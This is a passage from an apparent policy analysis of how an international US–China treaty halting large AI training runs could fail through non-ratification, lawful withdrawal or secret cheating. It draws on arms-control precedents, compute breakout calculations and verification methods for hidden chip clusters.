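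NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's test site. Liang reports that the signal had features typical of an explosion, but earthquakes can show them too, especially when only one good station records the event. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

A rough calculation shows why the claim is possible. An American official said the signal would correspond to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in direct contact with hard rock. The US National Academies estimated in a 2012 report that a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A muffled explosion of 200 to 400 tons could therefore have produced the same signal. A small earthquake could also have produced it.

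Ford finds the American claim highly credible. He argues that officials clearly had intelligence as well as seismic data, because they knew about preparations for tests. He also points to concerns the United States published in 2019 and 2020 about excavation and explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, and about China blocking data from monitoring stations. Ford once held DiNanno's job, so he is well informed, but he favours small American tests in response. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes, however, that the State Department did not mention any such test in its compliance report of April 2025, almost five years after the alleged test. The department may have had the evidence and kept it classified, or the evidence may have been weaker then.

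There is also a dispute about what the treaty bans. In NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis said that the text does not define an explosion and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball insists that all five recognised nuclear powers understand it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. Either reading would ban a test with a yield of hundreds of tons.

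The right entry for now is "alleged by the United States". If the allegation is true, China broke its own moratorium and probably the duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat a signed treaty's purpose, but it did not break a treaty in force. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* describes the Article 18 duty as widely understood to apply to both China and the United States.

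The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might have settled the matter, but no one can use them until it enters into force. American senators rejected the treaty partly because small tests might escape detection, and their vote helped keep the inspectors out. American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force, though, because it still needs ratification by eight other states.

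Both governments have had to look for substitutes. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments have been holding quiet talks about China's arsenal. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Floyd told Kommersant in November that if one major power resumed testing, others would very probably follow.

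### SALT II and the limits of voluntary compliance

The United States and the Soviet Union also observed SALT II, which neither had ratified. President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. It limited each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers to 2,400, and later to 2,250. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. Carter then asked senators to put off the vote, and they never held it.

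Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in 1982 he said he would not undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an old missile submarine dismantled to make room for a new one under the limits. He also accused the Soviet Union of violations, including a forbidden new missile, which Moscow said was an improved version of an old one. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. By then it had mostly kept to the treaty for more than seven years. Even if the treaty had been ratified, it would have expired almost a year earlier.

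But the two countries found it easier to stay within limits than to make cuts. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed, so it would have had to scrap about 250 to reach the final ceiling. It never did, because the treaty never entered into force. If a signed but unratified AI halt worked the same way, each side might refrain from larger training runs, but neither would be likely to hand over its chips for monitoring.

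### Is it the least deceptive failure?

Non-ratification arguably deceives partners least. Before a treaty is in force, each government can see that the other is not yet bound and can decline to disarm, share secrets or stop work. A partner that has been cheated finds out only after relying on the promise, perhaps for years. Even a lawful withdrawal comes after the partner has made plans that depend on the treaty. A state that signs and then fails to ratify wastes its partners' time, but they can protect themselves by waiting for ratification before they act.

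States cannot always wait for their partners to ratify, however. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, France wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany as a barrier against another invasion. It gave up the demand in return for British and American promises to defend it. The US Senate never voted on the American promise, and the British one lapsed because it depended on the American one. France could have known from the US Constitution that the American promise needed the Senate's consent, but the peace terms were settled by the time the guarantee failed.

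Negotiators also make such concessions when drafting a treaty. At Kyoto, other governments accepted emissions trading largely because the United States insisted on it, and they had to keep it after the United States declined to join.

Article 18 offers limited protection before ratification. Under an AI halt, building a superintelligence in that period would surely defeat the treaty's purpose. Scattering chips among secret sites probably would too, because the halt depends on finding the chips. One more large training run would much less clearly do so, and a government's lawyers could argue that a signatory may do it. The United States may already have released itself from its Article 18 duty under the test ban by announcing that it would not seek to ratify, though that is open to argument.

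### What happens while an AI halt waits

Ratification took less than six months for the INF Treaty, ten months for New START and more than four years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose ratifying an AI halt took eighteen months, and better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. By the end of that period, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that needed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP when the leaders signed (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about that much, so the prohibition on training above 10^24 FLOP would no longer exclude models of its ability.

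Scher and colleagues expect AI trained at the draft's limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. They say the parties can change the limits during negotiations or later. It would be safer to write reductions in the limits into the treaty itself, so that a legislature's delay in ratifying it did not accidentally loosen the halt.

Developers would also have a reason to hurry. The draft lets people keep using AI that already exists, so a company could gain by finishing its largest model just before the deadline. Something similar happened before the nuclear test ban, when France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996 and China held its last one two months before it signed. A few extra bomb tests did not ruin the ban, but a rush of training runs might produce the superintelligence that the halt was supposed to prevent.

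Neither country would want to stop first. Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause, so the United States could lose its whole lead if it stopped and waited a year for China. China would worry about falling further behind if it stopped while American companies kept going. Scher and colleagues warn that, in the meantime, chips could spread and AI could begin to speed up AI research, both of which would make a later halt harder to monitor.

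### Ways to shorten the wait

#### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, and this provisional application binds them while it lasts. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty on investment in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal found that provisional application had bound Russia and ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

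The parties to an AI halt could apply the treaty provisionally, freezing large training runs and beginning to declare chips on the day they signed. But a state can normally end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Energy Charter Treaty adds a delay of 60 days. An AI halt would need a delay too, or a state could give notice and start training the same day. Some senators would also object to a president applying a treaty before they had approved it.

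#### Executive agreements

An American president can make some international agreements without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement needs only simple majorities in both houses of Congress, as with the 1972 interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles. The president makes a sole executive agreement on his own authority. Both kinds can bind the United States under international law as fully as a treaty.

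A president acting alone could agree to an AI halt quickly but could not easily carry it out. Private companies own most of the American chips, and stopping their work would require legal powers, inspectors, penalties and money, some of which only Congress can supply. An agreement approved by both houses could include the necessary law. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which is not much easier than getting the 67 needed for a treaty.

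#### Entry-into-force conditions

The test ban's drafters gave each of 44 named states a veto by requiring all of them to ratify before the treaty took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only three named governments and forty others, and it was in force within two years. An AI halt could begin as soon as the United States and China ratified it, with other countries joining later. Developers in those countries would not be covered at first, but Scher and colleagues think the nearest of them would take a couple of years to catch up.

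The two governments could also exchange their ratification documents at one ceremony, as Washington and Moscow did with New START. Each could finish its approval at home and hold the document until the other was ready. Neither could then use waiting for the other as an excuse not to ratify, so each could learn more from the other's refusal. This arrangement would not help if the Senate rejected the treaty.

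#### Building the halt in stages

Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement gradually, in stages. Some of the benefits could then come before the full agreement is ratified. For example, governments could use an executive agreement to exchange lists of large computing facilities while legislatures considered the limits on training. Each government would see how well the other kept this modest promise before relying on one whose violation would be dangerous.

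The weakness of proceeding in stages is that AI development continues during the early ones, and a state that complies when little is at stake may not comply when a great deal is. If the parties do proceed in stages, it makes sense to locate the chips first, because knowing where they are would still help enforcement even if a later stage failed.

### The price of avoiding ratification

President Obama avoided a ratification fight over the Iran nuclear deal. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not have the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs, so he treated the deal as a political commitment, and nobody signed it. Congress gave itself a chance to block the deal, but Senate Democrats prevented a vote on a resolution disapproving it.

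In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. He did not have to give notice. Simone describes how the United States then used its financial power to deter other countries from trading with Iran, which undermined the deal for the members that stayed. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits.

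Ratification would not have guaranteed a different result, since presidents have also left arms treaties that the Senate approved. But the ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, and a treaty that had won 67 votes would have had some Republican support. The practical alternative in 2015 was probably no deal, and this one restrained Iran's programme for several years.

If a president could drop an AI halt overnight, the halt would be in a worse position than a deal based on sanctions relief, because it has nothing comparable that both sides can simply take back. A year of secret preparation or open training would leave knowledge and models that no later agreement could easily remove.

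### Where the US–China commitments stand

By these standards, the United States and China had promised each other very little about AI by the end of November 2026. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and doesn't indicate an agreement about superintelligence as MIRI defines it. The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

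According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Neither step would limit what anyone may build.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. By the Chinese account, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best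 option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, over Beijing's objections.

The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is closer to a rule of conduct, but it rests on one official's account of a conversation and concerns how armies use AI rather than how powerful AI becomes.

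Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with the heads of six American technology companies, and China was not involved. The Associated Press described it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It might give the companies useful practice with audits, but it gives Beijing no promise to rely on.

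| Commitment | Status | How a state gets out |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary, between the US president and companies | It binds no state |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Announced by each government in its own words | It stops attending or answering |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | It announces that it is leaving |
| SALT II after 1981 | Signed, never ratified, observed by choice | It stops observing the limits |
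| Test ban, for the United States and China | Signed, with the weak duty of Article 18 | It makes clear that it will not join |
| A halt applied provisionally | Binding while it lasts | It gives notice, with no delay unless the text sets one |
| A ratified halt on MIRI's terms | Binding | It gives twelve months' notice |

The United States and China have not yet signed any AI agreement with each other that either could refuse to ratify. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 and has not ratified it, but that treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China had no part in it. China's warmer language about safety is weak evidence that it would accept a halt, because China has not had to give up anything to use that language. Trump's opposition to global rules is more informative about the near future, because he would have to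 sign any halt agreement.

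## If a party leaves an AI halt lawfully

When a state gives notice that it is leaving an AI halt, its partners learn what it may do next and when it will be free to do it. Whether they can respond in time depends on the notice period, the breakout time and the response time. The breakout time is how long the state, once released, would need to build what the treaty forbids. The response time is how long its partners need to act, such as by persuading it to keep the halt, restarting their own programmes or disabling its computers. The partners are in danger if the response time is longer than the notice period and breakout time combined.

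The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, shows how much breakout time can matter. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the close of 1936. Japanese designers used the notice period to plan battleships almost twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, but the first of them, the Yamato, entered service only in December 1941. The other powers had seven years' warning, two from the notice period and five more because battleships were slow to build.

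A state that left an AI halt would already own data centres and chips, since MIRI's draft lets members keep running the AI they have. Its breakout time could therefore be a matter of weeks unless the chips were taken away first, which the draft's withdrawal article is meant to ensure.

### What the draft requires of a state that leaves

Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration, but a state may withdraw on twelve months' notice to the technical body if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. This is ordinary arms control language. However, the draft omits a common requirement, found in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the departing state say what those events were.

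During the twelve months before it leaves, the departing state must cooperate with the technical body and the Executive Council until they can certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after withdrawal. This includes sending its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable under supervision. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find anything like this in earlier withdrawal clauses. Some treaties do impose duties that outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, though paying investors is much easier for a state than giving up an industry.

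Read literally, Article XV would require a departing state to give up more than its AI chips. Members may keep using powerful models trained before the halt, but a state that left would have to show that it could no longer run them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. The draft also defines an advanced computer chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which covers many phone and car chips. The state could therefore lose the machines that make those too. The drafters may not have meant the clause to go so far.

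Article XII would still apply to a state that had left. It authorises what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force.

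Under the article, the attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must minimise harm to civilians where practical, may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the threat is gone. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. The attacker would not have to prove what the other side intended, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

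### Twelve months or four

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, and imagines that a country outside it, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and starts building a facility for them. Finke thinks a member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country.

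The length of the notice period is based on construction records. The fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. A member that gave notice when an outsider broke ground would be free of the halt at about the time the outsider could begin training. Finke notes that the figure would have to change if construction became faster, and that it assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases.

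Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. In support, Finke cites the disputes over how states left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The Washington treaty is an awkward example because it had a withdrawal clause, and Japan's use of it ended the treaty. But no party could leave before the end of 1936, so the treaty gives some support to barring withdrawal for a long period.

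The two proposals differ partly because they use notice for different purposes. Finke's four months are meant to protect the state that leaves, so that it does not have to keep its AI development paused while an outsider catches up, whereas MIRI's twelve months are meant to protect everyone else from that state. Finke agrees that advanced AI could endanger all of humanity, but deliberately assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips. Under that assumption, a partner's main remedy is to start training again itself. This might keep it from falling behind, but would not help if the danger is superintelligence itself, because two countries would then be trying to build it.

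Finke's agreement would also expire after five years unless its parties extended it or agreed on the conditions for relaxing it. A fixed term gives an impatient government a reason to wait instead of withdrawing. But every developer would also know the expiry date, and Finke acknowledges that companies confident the agreement would lapse could spend the last part of the term preparing for it.

Finke puts a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile among the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. That is fairly short for international agreements in general, though longer than in some important arms treaties.

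| Agreement | Notice | What a departing member would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | New weapons, if it had destroyed its old ones |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Material for a bomb and a working design, if it had complied |
| Finke's proposal | Four months | Possibly nothing, if it had kept its chips and data centres |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | Interceptor missiles and radars |
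| MIRI's draft | Twelve months | New chips and the equipment to make them, if it had complied |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | New battleships |

(Finke's appendix gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of that treaty says three.)

The short notice periods in older arms treaties were tolerable because the banned weapons took so long to build. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 but did not put its first interceptor into a silo in Alaska until July 2004. The percentile is useful for judging what governments will accept, but it is a poor guide to what would be safe for AI, because few of those agreements can have banned something that a departing state could produce in a month.

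### How fast a departing state could train

A simple calculation shows where the figure of a month comes from. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any particular country. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to the rating the draft gives for an H100. No training run uses a chip's full speed, so suppose it uses 40%. Then 100,000 chips together perform

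100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, would take about 29 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days. The table gives the times for smaller and larger stocks of chips.

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
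| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $3 billion, which either superpower could afford many times over. The assumptions may also underestimate the chips' speed. When Scher and colleagues estimated how long sixteen chips would take, they assumed 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic that runs twice as fast. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days and 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

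A state with 100,000 chips could give notice, obey every rule until the notice period ends, and keep its chips. It could then train a model using 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The model would be ready about five months after the announcement under a four-month notice period, or about thirteen months after it under a twelve-month period. Even if the partners spend the full twelve months trying to persuade the state to stay, the model is only 29 days away if they fail. Notice therefore protects the halt only if the state changes its mind or somebody disables the chips before the notice period ends.

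Disabling the chips would greatly delay a state that left the halt. Scher and colleagues think that if existing chips and the supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Even partial removal would help, since a state that gave up 90,000 of its 100,000 chips would need 289 days for a 10^26 FLOP training run instead of 29.

#### What the calculation omits

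A breakout would probably take longer than the training run alone, because the halt would have interrupted the research needed for the run. By the time a state left, its best researchers might have spent years in other work, and nobody would have practised running a very large cluster. Developers usually do many smaller experiments before a big run, and some big runs fail. The state might also have to rewire its data centres, since the draft allows the technical body to restrict the speed of connections between chips to make large-scale training difficult.

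Other omissions make the estimate too long. A departing state could continue training a powerful model that existed before the halt instead of starting from nothing. On 100,000 chips, 10^25 FLOP of further training would take about three days. The state could also prepare during the notice period by recruiting staff, collecting data and securing electricity, none of which the draft clearly forbids. Its researchers would also have existing AI to help them catch up.

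Nobody knows how much training superintelligence would require, or whether more training of the present kind would produce it at all. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the partners would have a month before the state's 100,000 chips finished the training. If it took 10^28, they would have eight years, though better algorithms could shorten that. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, four years of renewed research would cut 10^28 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^26, which the same chips could do in 36 days. The partners could not tell which estimate was right before the state finished training, so they would be wise to plan for the shorter one.

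### Would a great power give up its chips?

In theory, Article XV works because it lengthens a departing state's breakout time from weeks to years before releasing that state. But this requires the state's cooperation, and the state most likely to leave has the least reason to cooperate.

The obvious reason for the United States or China to invoke its supreme interests would be evidence that someone else was close to superintelligence. It would want to leave so that it could train large models, but Article XV would release it only after it had lost the means to do so. A government with a milder complaint, such as harm to its economy, would usually do better to stay, because members can still use existing AI. A great power therefore seems unlikely both to want to leave and to accept these terms. A small country with few chips might, if it could rent computing power abroad.

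A departing superpower could also stall, because it would keep its veto on the Executive Council during the twelve-month notice period. If China were leaving, it could reject every destination proposed for its chips and veto the technical body's methods for destroying them. The draft sets no deadlines within the notice period, so the departing state could cooperate on minor matters for most of the year and refuse the important ones at the end.

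In the United States, private companies own most of the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain to bring chips into monitored facilities, but it would have to compensate the owners. Destroying the chips or transferring them to foreign control would presumably cost at least as much. A president who wanted to leave the halt would have little reason to ask Congress for the money.

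Article XV's requirement would be useful even if the withdrawing state refused to meet it. Keeping its chips after giving notice would be an open breach, which would give its partners fairly clear evidence of its intentions, possibly months before the withdrawal took effect. Without the article, keeping the chips would be lawful, and the partners could spend the notice year arguing over what the state intended.

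Scher and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. They say an AI halt needs barriers to withdrawal, and then acknowledge that "in practice, this is challenging". Their example is North Korea, which went on building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. They describe their own draft as sticking to minimal methods of deterrence and mention three stronger ones:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut them down.
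- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips, which would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval.
- Governments could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

All three would give others the means of disabling the chips before anyone decided to leave. But the technology for the first two is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop dependable controls on chips. That estimate assumes an owner who might tamper with the controls but would face serious consequences if caught. A state that had openly announced its departure would have the chips, plenty of engineers and much less reason to fear discovery, so the controls would have to withstand a harder attack than the estimate assumes.

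Shutdown switches would also raise a political problem. Each government would have to let its main rival turn off computers that its hospitals and banks might depend on, and the rival might be tempted to do so in a crisis unrelated to superintelligence.

### Would the threat of force work?

If a state refused to give up its chips, the draft would rely on the threat of attack in Article XII. Scher and colleagues chose to spell this threat out, although similar treaties usually leave it implicit. They reason that a state is easier to deter if it knows exactly what would provoke an attack. The draft would also make an attack easier to carry out, because members would have to report the location and type of the chips in every covered cluster and update the register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also think that data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

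They cite as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These are less encouraging because neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China have hundreds or thousands of them, so an attack on either one's data centres could begin a nuclear war.

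Scher and colleagues would answer that the alternative is just as bad, because they consider a non-member's creation of a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A leader who shared that belief might order an attack. But the threat deters the departing state only if its leaders believe he would carry it out. They may doubt it, because they probably take the danger less seriously than he does, or they would not be leaving. Sabotage by cyberattack is a more credible threat because it is less likely to start a war, but it is also less certain to work.

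Timing would make the decision harder still. On 100,000 chips, a state would pass the draft's training limit about seven hours after it started. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused member five days to explain itself, during which the same chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A partner that waited for proof of forbidden training might therefore be too late. It would have to make its plans during the notice period and perhaps attack before the state was free of the treaty. The draft permits such an attack if there is credible evidence that the state "imminently intends" to build superintelligence, but the partner might then bomb a country that was about to change its mind.

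The legal basis is also uncertain. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI counts as one. Members promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the draft's conditions, but a state that had left the agreement would be unlikely to feel bound by that promise if its data centres were attacked.

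#### Would it keep states from joining?

Article XII covers non-members too, so a state could not avoid it by staying out. But joining would carry two further risks, because the state would have to tell its rivals where its chips were and would lose them if it ever left.

The usual theory is that an easy exit encourages states to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes exit clauses as insurance, because a state can leave if others do or if circumstances change. Long notice periods should also encourage membership by making it harder for partners to leave suddenly for their own advantage. Article XV fully provides this protection against sudden exits but very little of the insurance. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), arms control negotiators face much the same difficulty, because they want results that last but legislatures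 want a way out if the country's security changes.

Finke thinks governments' willingness to accept such terms would depend on how dangerous they believed AI to be, and notes that fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspections that would once have seemed intolerable. That is a fair point, and no government would consider MIRI's draft unless it greatly feared AI. But Article XII requires much more than inspections. The Senate would have to consent to a text that recognised China's right, in some circumstances, to destroy American data centres, and China's leaders would have to accept the same right for the United States. Finke also warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

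### Would one exit lead to others?

Scher and colleagues expect that if one country withdrew to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Whether they had reason to would depend largely on what happened to the first country's chips.

If the departing state really gave them up, its partners could keep to the halt, since it would be less able to build superintelligence than before. If it kept them, the other superpower would probably stop complying too. It could lawfully do so at once, without giving notice, because the departing state would have openly breached a central provision. The departing state would still be legally bound until the year was over, so it could be the last one allowed to train. It might anticipate this and start training before the year ended.

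If an agreement let departing states keep their chips, each side would have a reason to give notice first. Suppose the United States gave notice on 1 March and China responded on 1 April. Whatever the length of the notice period, the United States would be free of the halt a month earlier, and in the example above a month is enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. A government that merely suspected its rival was about to leave might therefore give notice first.

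A longer notice period would give both governments more time to reconsider and revoke their notices, though it would not close that gap. In the United States, it would also raise the chance that a new president takes office before the withdrawal takes effect, because an inauguration day falls within a quarter of twelve-month periods but only a twelfth of four-month ones. That would help little if a president gave notice soon after taking office. A state that had already destroyed most of its chips would also have less to gain by coming back.

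If one of the two superpowers left, the Executive Council would consist of the other alone, unless it had added members by then. Under the draft, the Council can amend the agreement by consensus of its members. If the United States left, its allies would therefore have to decide whether to stay in a halt whose rules China could change alone.

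## If a party cheats on an AI halt in secret

A state that leaves an AI halt lawfully tells its partners when it will be free to train, but if it cheats in secret, they can begin to respond only once they find out. Suppose the secret project needs ten months. If the partners discover it after eight and need three more to stop it, they will be a month too late.

Discovering a violation late does less harm under most treaties than it would under an AI halt. A state that has secretly built a forbidden missile can still scrap it, and its partners can impose sanctions until it does. If a state secretly built a superintelligence, its partners might be unable to respond, because the superintelligence might kill them or make the state too powerful to punish. A government considering cheating would therefore care much more about whether its partners would find the project before it was finished than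 about what they would do afterwards.

The secret project could be a banned training run or banned research into better algorithms. Research is much harder to detect because it may need only a few skilled people and some ordinary computers, while a large training run needs thousands of chips.

### Hidden training runs

A large training run needs specialised chips, a building to hold and cool them, and a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 10,000 would draw 13 megawatts, and the report cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. But 1,000 would draw only 1.3 megawatts, which is no more than many factories use. Power use is also becoming a weaker clue, because the computation chips can do per watt grows about 1.6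 times each year. MIRI's draft bans research into more efficient AI chips partly for this reason.

New chips are fairly easy to track. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. China is building its own supply chain, which would also need monitoring. The draft would have governments track chips from the factory, list them by serial number where they could, give 14 days' notice before moving any, and count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

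Inspectors, cameras and power meters inside the declared facilities would check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Chips that companies bought before the halt are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. According to the draft's appendix, the search for the smallest covered clusters is expected to take two years, far longer than the 120-day deadline.

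Article X of the draft relies largely on the intelligence services of the United States and China to find undeclared clusters. Each party could use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence, and would promise not to interfere with other parties' means or deliberately conceal anything from them. Hiding a data centre would therefore be a violation even before anyone trained a model in it. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would make its own assessment.

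Article X also protects whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancels any contract that would stop them from speaking, and offers asylum to them and their families. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives informants no such protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies and official interviews, as highly feasible and usable within a year. A defector exposed the Soviet germ programme, though only after more than fourteen years. But asylum helps only those who can leave the country, and a government with a secret project would watch its staff closely.

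Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be for checking another country at different cluster sizes. The table gives some of their ratings, which are their own estimates, not trial results.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking sales and supplies | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
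| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Not rated as useful |
| Spies and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

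#### What other assessments found

Most of these methods work better together. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that satellite and infrared images would be especially useful if inspectors could then visit the suspect sites. They also suggest checking suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors would check a building's design too, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to make sure it has no rooms they have not seen.

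A year later, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) was more cautious about a government that was hiding its chips. It concluded that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. It also estimated how large a hidden cluster could be. Manufacturers had made about 20.2 million AI chips, and outsiders could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

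A million is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many chips anyone has hidden, and the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners. But a secret project might need only about 10,000, so counting chips could not by itself confirm or rule out a suspected violation.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more confident. It considers an illicit operation spread over many sites and concludes that, with all its detection methods combined, such an operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret. MIRI wants a halt, so it probably leans towards optimism here. Its conclusion is still compatible with the other one, because a project can be unlikely to stay hidden and still be impossible to rule out. But a government deciding whether to keep its own promise may want to be nearly certain that its rival is keeping its promise too.

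### Who could send the inspectors

A party with credible information about a suspicious site could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the other country had not declared. Once the Executive Council approved the visit, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

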